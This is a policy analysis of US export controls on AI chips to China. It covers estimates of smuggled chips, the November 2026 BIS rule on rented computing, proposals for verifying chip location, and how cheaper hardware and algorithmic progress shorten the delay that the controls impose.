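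China's chip industry might have grown more slowly without controls. Private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would presumably have bought far more from Nvidia if both governments had let them, and Huawei would have had fewer customers to learn from. The controls therefore probably did increase demand for Chinese chips. But the controls on equipment and HBM also limit how much Huawei can make for those customers. With plenty of orders and unrestricted access to EUV machines, China's chip industry would be a much stronger competitor.

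Selling China chips would therefore have quite different effects from selling it chipmaking equipment. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would provide nearly three times the computing power China is likely to produce in 2026, so any boost the chip controls have given its domestic industry is far too small to replace the imports they could prevent. Large sales might, however, take orders away from Huawei and slow its progress, but only if Beijing allowed Chinese companies to buy the chips.

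## Tracking chips after sale: smuggling, resale and rented access

Once a machine has left its maker, export controls work only if someone can find out where it is and who is using it. Five of the six qualities that Goodman and colleagues listed in 1995 affect how easily that can be done: size, age, the number of units in the field, the use of dealers and the entry-level price. AI hardware scores very differently on them depending on whether the unit considered is a chip, a server or a data center.

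| Quality | One H100 accelerator | Server with eight | Data center with 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Fits in a carry-on bag | About 130 kilograms and 10 kilowatts | A building drawing over 25 megawatts |
| Age | Owners can resell it separately | Owners can resell it whole | Stays put, though its contents change |
| Number | Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 | Up to 740,000 a year | About 1,100 would hold the world's stock |
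| Dealers | Server makers buy most of them | Distributors and resellers in many countries | Usually none |
| Entry price | About $25,000 | $200,000 or more | About $500 million for the chips |

A single chip does worse than the workstations of 1995 on nearly every criterion, and a server does little better. Even a newer server, at $450,000, is below the study's $500,000 threshold, and adjusting for thirty years of inflation would put it further below. Nvidia's latest racks, which need liquid cooling, are closer to an old supercomputer.

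Large data centers are about as easy to track as traditional supercomputers were. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the world had AI chips equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. They would fill 1,100 data centers of 20,000 each, which is within the range (200 to several thousand units) where vendors in 1995 expected to lose track. They would fill about 29,000 data centers of 760 each, the size at which BIS's new rule on rented computing starts to apply. Governments can therefore keep track of data centers only if they ignore the small ones.

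AI chip export controls can miss more diversions without failing than the 1990s supercomputer controls could, because a diverted server with eight chips is less than a thousandth of the cluster that trains a leading model, whereas a diverted Cray was a complete supercomputer. The danger is that many small diversions add up.

Smugglers have obtained AI chips while they were still new, sooner than the 1995 study's two-year lag between first shipment and loss of control would suggest. The *Financial Times* found Nvidia's B200 widely available in China between April and July 2025, only months after Nvidia began shipping it in volume. Epoch AI thinks that Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, made up about half of what smugglers brought in that year. A second-hand market for AI chips is certainly coming too, since American data centers are already retiring H200s, according to Tang and Tran.

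Inspectors are right to look in data centers, but they also need to count the chips inside. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. An official who checked only that the data centers existed would have missed the difference of about 50,000. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, proposes that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner. With a register of these notices, inspectors would know how many chips to expect in each data center.

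### How many restricted chips are in China?

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. Its estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. This estimate came from a simulation that varied the number of smuggling operations and the size of their orders, based where possible on cases from six news outlets. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers this figure unreliable.

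Epoch AI made two estimates for 2024 and 2025 together. One starts from chips that investigators or journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers:

smuggled computing = computing in alleged cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

The alleged cases add up to 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling was detected, and its central estimate of the total smuggled is 530,000. In effect, Epoch AI discounts the alleged total by roughly half and then multiplies by four. There is little direct evidence of how much chip smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI based the multiplier partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its plausible range for the detection rate is 10 to 80 percent, which alone can change the estimate eightfold.

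The other estimate starts from the Chinese black market:

smuggled computing = number of vendors × computing sold by each ÷ share of smuggling that goes through vendors

Epoch AI based its estimate for 2024 on 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips passed through such vendors. Its estimate for both years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

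Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either estimate's range because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both as if their errors were unrelated. But both estimates rely on several of the same news reports, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, gives the most recent and highest figure for restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Its public evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times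 the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

Some mismatch is normal, and the customs category also includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. Nanos and colleagues think many of these are AI servers because those in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026. They estimate that trade at $11 billion or more for the year. The price is good evidence that the servers contain AI chips, but not of whether the exporter had a license. The 1.5-gigawatt figure also relies partly on private data that outsiders cannot check.

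For comparison with the other estimates, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks to equal about 1.9 million H100s.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | Share of China's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 100,000 | 10 percent of training capacity acquired that year (range 1 to 40) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | About a third of the total |
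| Nanos and colleagues | Up to December 2026 | 1.2 to 1.9 million | Roughly 35 to 45 percent of the total |

The last share is a rough calculation. It adds the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies will probably make in 2026 to the roughly 1.2 million that China had made or legally imported by the end of 2025. It leaves out licensed imports in 2026, and including them would lower the share.

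The three estimates are compatible, because smuggling grew and the later ones cover more time. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were only about 3 percent of the world's stock, but they made up a third of China's computing supply. They provided about as much computing as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would account for about a fifth of China's computing, and at the high end for more than half.

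### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the computing in Epoch AI's list of allegations. One is a US indictment of several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a company that lacked the capacity to store or use them. The authorities also arrested an executive. Prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, though other passages in the indictment suggest they think at least half of the $2.5 billion did. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment made the case public, so the government may have other investigations under way that it has not disclosed.

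The other is Megaspeed. Epoch AI includes the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers in the list and values them at $1.7 billion, but its model allows that none of them may have gone to China. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Megaspeed's dealings with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that American policymakers are examining the company's connections to the Chinese government.

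Hao Global made a plea deal over a scheme believed to have brought 1,776 Nvidia H100 chips to China. In a separate case, Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

These cases are far larger than the supercomputer diversions that caused a scandal in 1997. Washington got the best-known of those computers moved, but recovering smuggled AI chips would be harder because they are scattered among many owners. Chinese law also does not forbid their sale, so buyers have no legal reason to give them up.

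According to the 1995 study, a working control would make buyers who evaded it pay more, wait longer and go without the maker's support and training. Buyers of smuggled chips still face some of these disadvantages. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the maker's price, but a company that can't get enough computing any other way may be willing to pay that.

### Renting instead of buying

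These estimates exclude chips outside China that Chinese customers use over a network. Until November 2026, most such rentals were legal. Export controls apply when someone sends a controlled item, or its software or technical details, to another country or person. A customer who rents computing receives none of these, but sends a program and data to the chip and gets back the results, which might be a fully trained model.

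*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces the legal position to January 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing power through a grid or cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, well before the AI chip controls. Under those opinions, a data center in Malaysia could let a Chinese company use thousands of chips that nobody could legally ship to it.

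Rented access barely existed in the early 1990s. According to the 1994 paper by Goodman and colleagues, Russian scientists had extremely limited means of using a supercomputer remotely, and email was only then becoming generally available. A buyer who wanted a supercomputer's results usually had to obtain the machine itself. The safeguards of the time also restricted who could use a licensed machine abroad and what they could run on it. The AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023 were narrower, dealing mostly with where the chip went and who owned it.

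Megaspeed built data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the computing to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The investigation has focused on the 50,000 GPUs that seem to be missing, but Nvidia found 86,000 others in place, and Megaspeed could legally rent those to Chinese customers. For a Chinese developer, a rented chip in Malaysia may be nearly as useful as a smuggled one at home, and it comes with a reliable power supply and Nvidia's support.

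Rented computing has one advantage for governments. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off immediately. Nobody can do that with a smuggled chip. However, cloud companies may not know who the real customer is, and Chinese users have reportedly used intermediaries to hide their identities.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

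*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced a rule that took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19. The rule's main provision requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider applications case by case.

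The duty continues after the sale. If a data center buys chips to serve other customers and later begins to supply that much computing to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. The firm also notes that a supplier can't avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server, because the rule applies however small the share of American content.

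Data centers that were already providing such services before publication have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

A separate provision is aimed at smuggling at least as much as at rentals. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files certain reports.

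The text of the rule's remote-access provision covers data centers in any foreign country, and gives the 90 days to those already serving Chinese companies. Shipments already on their way get a separate allowance of 30 days, with conditions. Early news coverage misreported some of these terms. Johnson described the provision as covering data centers in embargoed countries, and the 90 days as a grace period for chip sales already in progress.

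The rule has a large exemption for commercial recommender systems, the models that choose what to show users of online shops and social media. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat. That is reasonable, but a customer could use the same chips to train a language model the next day. The customer would need a license to do so, and enforcing that requirement depends on the data center knowing what its customer is doing.

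It also does not cover data centers inside the United States, because installing a chip there isn't an export. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Closing that gap probably requires legislation from Congress. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export-control law to cloud computing, but it had not become law by early December 2026. An expert group convened by Tang and Tran's institute thought that limits on overseas data centers were quite practical, because BIS can attach conditions to chip exports. The group expected more legal difficulty with remote use of chips in the United States.

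The first effects came quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks suspended loans for related projects, and that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. These sales may themselves lead to diversion, because they put many used accelerators on the market in the countries where BIS fears it, while Chinese companies that relied on renting need a replacement. Tang and Tran had warned in February that tighter limits on the cloud could increase smuggling.

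It is also unclear how vigorously BIS will enforce the rule. The agency's press release says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. According to TechSpot, McGuire called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted publication to the end.

### Watching the machine

In the 1990s, a license for a supercomputer often came with a safeguards plan for the buyer's site. The rules of 1992 set five levels of safeguards:

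| Destination | Requirement |
|---|---|
| United States and Japan | None |
| Major allies, such as Britain and France | Minimal |
| Others, such as South Korea and Sweden | A safeguards plan |
| Less trusted countries | A plan and certification by the importing government |
| Restricted countries, such as Iran | All safeguards, but usually a refusal |

A plan could include round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded what the computer ran, and limits on who could use it. Goodman and colleagues add that in practice vendors relied on the staff who serviced the machines as their "eyes and ears". Traditional supercomputers needed regular servicing, so the vendor usually knew where a machine was and had some idea of how its owner was using it.

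This tracking failed for multiprocessor workstations that ran for years without a service visit. In 1995, Cray and Silicon Graphics were still confident that they knew where nearly all of their cabinets were, but they could no longer know how many processors each one contained. Megaspeed's data centers present a similar problem, except that chips seem to have been removed rather than added.

AI servers also run without much help from Nvidia. One reported order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese company was large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia's staff, but they came to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. A site visit can establish only that the chips are there on that day.

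Safeguards also depend on whether the government of the country where the machine is located is able and willing to prevent diversion. Goodman and colleagues observed in 1994 that the Soviet Union had clearly been able to do this but perhaps not willing, while the new Russian government was more willing but less able. China today is able to help but has little reason to, which is why Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify how Chinese buyers use the chips they import under license. Malaysia and Singapore have more reason to cooperate, in part because the November rule includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

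### Asking the chip where it is

Location verification would replace some site visits with a signal from the chip. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

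Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, round trip, it must be within about 1,000 kilometers of that server. This rules out China, some 2,500 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

According to Tang and Tran, early versions of location checks can place a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to distinguish southern Malaysia from Shenzhen, but not northern Vietnam from southern China. The checks don't work on a chip without a network connection, so the authorities have to find out whether its owner smuggled it, switched it off or threw it away. The expert group therefore saw location checks mainly as a way to decide where to send inspectors. The checks also do nothing about rentals, since a company in Beijing could be renting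 a chip that is correctly located in Malaysia.

Nvidia has developed software that shows which country a chip is in. It seems to work only on the Blackwell generation, and not on the older H100s that made up much of the early smuggling. Customers choose whether to install it, and Nvidia stresses that it cannot use the software to switch off a chip remotely. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for exported chips above the control thresholds. CNAS argues that BIS could start without a new law by granting licenses on the condition that foreign owners regularly prove their chips are not in China.

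### Measuring what the chip does

Finding a chip does not reveal what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring or restricting AI hardware by how close they are to use. The most mature methods work on whole data centers. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large data center, but they can't distinguish AI from a climate simulation. No published study gives the rate of false alarms.

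Methods that build the monitoring into the chip are much less advanced. The 1994 paper already considered a simple one. Its authors suggested that manufacturers could sell special circuit boards whose communication links ended before the edge of the board, so that a buyer could not connect the processors on one board with those on another. Today's proposals would count a chip's operations and stop it when it exceeded a licensed allowance. Ansari describes three designs:

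| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 tiny security circuits spread across the chip | An attacker has to defeat many of them, and they take up under 1 percent of an H100 | All of them are physically exposed |
| A separate processor in a sealed case that checks everything going in and out | Easier to protect | A single point of failure, with an unknown cost in speed |
| The performance counters that the H100 already has | Cheapest and quickest | Designed for debugging, so easiest to tamper with |

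None of these designs exists as a working product. Ansari thinks they should meet the same standard as nuclear inspection, where seals and instruments need only show that someone has interfered with them. That standard makes sense for a data center in Malaysia, where an inspector can check the seal. It would achieve much less in China, where an owner could break the seal and keep using the chip unless the chip was also designed to stop working.

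According to an estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip metering, and it would take another four years for enough of the chips in use to have it. If Nvidia kept selling at its 2026 rate, it would sell 9 to 24 million accelerators before the first ones with meters appeared.

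## Falling chip prices and more efficient algorithms

Even if BIS knew where every chip was, its controls would weaken over time, because a given sum buys more computing each year and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. A buyer who has a thousandth of the computing a task needs today may have enough within a few years without smuggling chips.

### Two lines that cross

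The 1995 Stanford study charted the same process for supercomputers, with a rising line for the lower bound of controllability and a falling line for the computing power a given task needs. Goodman and colleagues expected better hardware to weaken the controls more than falling requirements would. Their forecasts imply that the lower bound was rising by 35 to 40 percent a year, while they expected only "some drift" in what existing applications required.

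Once widely available computers are powerful enough for a task, export controls can no longer restrict it, but they can still restrict more demanding tasks. Engineers usually use faster machines for bigger problems, such as weather models with finer grids, and sometimes find new uses for them. The controls could survive as long as important new tasks kept emerging that needed more powerful computers than those widely available, but by the late 1990s too few did.

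AI differs from the 1995 picture in that the falling line is probably the steeper of the two.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* adds up the TPP of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides the total by what buyers paid. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years.

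Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100, and then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A longer comparison gives the same average. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Price-performance therefore improved 37-fold in about nine years, or 49 percent a year.

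Part of the recent gain in performance per dollar comes from the 4-bit arithmetic that raises the newest chips' TPP. According to Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 gives 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, but only about 1.5 times when both chips use 8-bit numbers.

GPU rental prices, however, rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush to rent GPUs in the spring, driven by demand for Anthropic's and open models and by newly funded AI companies. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October an index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成*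 (2026), in the newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報), also puts the year's increase at nearly 60 percent and mentions tight credit as a possible cause.

Newer chips did not make computing much cheaper to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, four times the October price of an H100 for about three and a half times the TPP. The comparison is rough because the two prices come from different measures. Companies that buy their servers also face price increases. Stanciuc's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reported that Nvidia's biggest customers would pay over 15 percent more from early 2027 because of the cost of memory.

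A shortage like this delays the long-run trend but does not necessarily change it. With progress of 49 percent a year, a 15 percent price rise cancels about four months of progress, and a 60 percent rise about fourteen. The shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers in late November, although EconoTimes found that the H100, H200 and B200 all rose in price in the week to November 28.

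### What a dollar buys in China

In the 1990s, buyers in restricted countries could benefit from falling prices because dealers sold the same workstations almost everywhere. Chinese buyers of AI chips have done much worse. In 2024 and 2025 the H20 gave them about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and it did not get faster because the export rule fixed its speed. Meanwhile, American buyers were moving to newer chips such as the GB300, which by the third quarter of 2025 provided seven times as much computing per dollar as the H20. The H20 is better value for inference than these figures show because it has fast memory, but it still does not improve from year to year.

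Smuggled chips became more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the price of a server built on the A100 had risen from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 since late 2025. The price of Nvidia's B300 server had doubled in six months to more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported a similar doubling in April 2026 and attributed it to the crackdown on smuggling. According to Tom's Hardware, prices also rose because Chinese customs was holding up chips that both governments had approved.

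A server with eight B300s, bought on the Chinese black market for $1.1 million, provided about 0.4 units of TPP per dollar. An H100 server bought legally for $200,000 provided about 0.6. A Chinese company buying the newest server this way therefore got less computing power per dollar than an American company could get from the previous generation.

Unlike the 1990s controls, AI chip controls can make price-performance improve much more slowly for restricted buyers than on the open market. But the effect depends on policy. If the US and Chinese governments both allow a Chinese company to buy H200s, it immediately gets about three times the performance per dollar of the H20, which equals nearly three years of progress at the open-market rate.

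### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure an improvement in training methods by how much computing it saves. If a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the operations, the gain is threefold. Most estimates include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, because both reduce the computing needed.

One approach fits a statistical model to published AI systems. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a formula of this kind:

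L = E + A ÷ (pN)^α + B ÷ (qD)^β

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the amount of text it trained on. E is the error that would remain however large the model. A, B, α and β are constants, and p and q measure how well the methods of the time use parameters and text. The researchers assumed that p and q grow at a steady rate and found the rate that best fit several hundred language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year.

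Ho acknowledged the paper's weaknesses in 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The paper's formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Ho cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the growth rate could be up to nine times slower after correcting for this.

The other approach picks a level of capability, finds the model that first reached it, and tracks how much computing later models needed to match it. The estimate of 60-fold a year comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, as does Barnett. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate trend line for each five-point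 step on the index. The computing needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold when he averaged the lines and gave more weight to those he trusted more. He rounded the second figure to 60.

The higher figure depends heavily on the line for 45 points, which covers less than seven months of data and implies a 30,000-fold fall per year. Without that line, the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25, and removing the next steepest line as well lowers it to about 17, close to the median. A critic in the comments suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44 and a median of 16. Although the critic disagreed with Scher's method, he or she forecast that the computing needed to reach 65 points would fall about 13-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, which is close to Scher's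 median.

The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The models Scher studied also benefited from post-training, which includes teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Ho puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, but those models need more computing each time someone uses them. Developers also increasingly aim their training at popular benchmarks, which makes later models look more efficient than they are.

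Scher measured catch-up, or how few resources others need to reproduce an existing capability. This is usually easier than reaching the capability first, because a later developer knows that it is possible and can use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training computing. Catch-up is the right measure for a restricted buyer, but part of the gain depends on access to the leading developer's models or their output.

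*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running, not training, models at a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 critique of such estimates, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models to exclude the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

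| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 (range 1.5 to 64) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3 |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 57 |
| Scher, personal forecast | Catching up, the following year | 20 (range 2 to 200) |
| Ho's 2026 essay, best guess | All training | 10 (range 2 to 50) |

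Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain a year is a reasonable central figure, though he warned that it might change from day to day. One of his simpler comparisons implies a gain of only two- to fivefold a year. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on the MMLU exam.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A tenfold gain each year would amount to a millionfold gain in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and their designs don't look different enough to explain a factor of a million. Ho thinks better data explains much of the difference. The rest may come from methods that save more computing as models get larger.

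Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes they tested improved it 7.9-fold together, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold. The estimate by Ho and colleagues for the same period, 2012 to 2023, amounts to 22,000-fold.

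To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues let the efficiency gain depend on scale, meaning the number of operations the old method uses. The gain is that number divided by the number of operations the new method needs to match the old one's performance. For most components, the gain hardly changed with scale. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the 2017 design used in nearly all of today's language models. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of prediction error and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which takes more computing to reach. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain.

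Developers also learned to balance the size of a model against the amount of text it trains on, which raised efficiency 3.7-fold at the 2023 scale. The remaining changes raised it about 2.6-fold, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that total. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to better hardware.

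This is suggestive, but the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure comes from extending the LSTM trend about 100,000-fold beyond the data. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in published models and found it negligible. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between innovations that need large amounts of computing and those that help at any scale. It puts the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold for runs of about 10¹⁹ operations. This supports the idea that the switch was important but can't confirm how the gain grows in larger runs.

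If the finding holds, a shortage of chips costs a developer more than the chips themselves. The developer also gets less benefit from each new method, and may never discover some of them, because they look unimpressive in small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the extreme case as a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the available algorithms, and T is the developer's computing power for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't help until the developer gets more computing power.

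The same paper raises a different possibility, which is that developers found methods that suit large scale because they had more computing every year and looked for ways to use it. A developer with a fixed supply would look for other methods and might find them. DeepSeek is the usual example. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million H800 hours, or about eight weeks on 2,000 chips. That is little computing for a leading model, but it is far above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues found small gains, so DeepSeek could still benefit from methods that need scale.

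The largest scale-dependent gain, the switch to Transformers, has also already happened, and Chinese developers use Transformers too. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with a version that used 2017-era components and found that both improved with scale at almost the same rate. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt that past rates of progress will continue, for leaders as well as followers. It is weaker evidence that Chinese companies will miss out on future gains.

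### How long the wait is

Suppose a task needs G times as much computing as a restricted buyer can afford. Each year the buyer's money buys h times as much computing, and the task needs a times less. The shortfall after t years is G ÷ (h × a)^t. It disappears when

t = ln G ÷ ln(h × a)

If G is 1,000 and h is 1.4, the wait is 4.8 years when a is 3 and 1.6 years when a is 60. Replacing 1.4 with Epoch AI's current figure of 1.49 shortens these waits to 4.6 and 1.5 years. The table gives the wait in years for other assumptions. The last column is for a buyer whose price-performance doesn't improve, as with the H20. The lowest value of a, 1.5, is about the highest consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' results for small models.

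| Algorithmic gain per year (a) | G = 10, h = 1.49 | G = 100, h = 1.49 | G = 1,000, h = 1.49 | G = 1,000, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 17.0 |
| 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The uncertainty about algorithms matters much more than chip prices do. If algorithms improve quickly (a = 10), stopping all improvement in the buyer's hardware adds only about five months to a wait of two and a half years. If they improve slowly (a = 1.5), it doubles the wait. Hardware controls are therefore most valuable against a fixed target when algorithms improve slowly, which is also when a government has the least need to hurry.

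Widening the gap also has a limited effect, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of G. A control that halves a rival's computing adds about six months of delay if a is 3 and three months if a is 10. For a buyer with a fixed budget, the tripling of A100 server prices in China adds about nine months and five months, respectively.

The formula assumes a constant budget. If the buyer doubles its spending every year, the 4.6-year wait at a = 3 falls to about three years. If chips are unavailable at any price, h should instead be the growth in the buyer's actual supply. The formula also assumes that the restricted buyer learns of every improvement immediately, although leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

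A thousandfold fall within a few years is plausible. The trend in Scher's longest data series, from March 2023 to August 2025, implies a total fall of nearly 800-fold. That series covers the lowest capability level he measured, and distillation probably contributed to the fall.

### Limits that have to keep falling

Barnett applies the same reasoning to his hypothetical international ban on large training runs. The ban would work only if every dangerous model needed a large, monitored cluster and every model below the limit was harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually a developer could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and he rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse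 but the spread of hardware as only difficult to reverse.

BIS's November 2026 threshold for data centers that serve Chinese companies, about 760 H100s, shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose BIS wanted to keep the threshold at the capability that a site of that size can train today, with training runs of the same length. The threshold would have to fall to about 28 H100s within three years if a is 3, and below a single H100 if a is 10. Officials in the 1990s had to keep raising their threshold, whereas a limit meant to contain a fixed AI capability has to fall until it reaches ordinary equipment.

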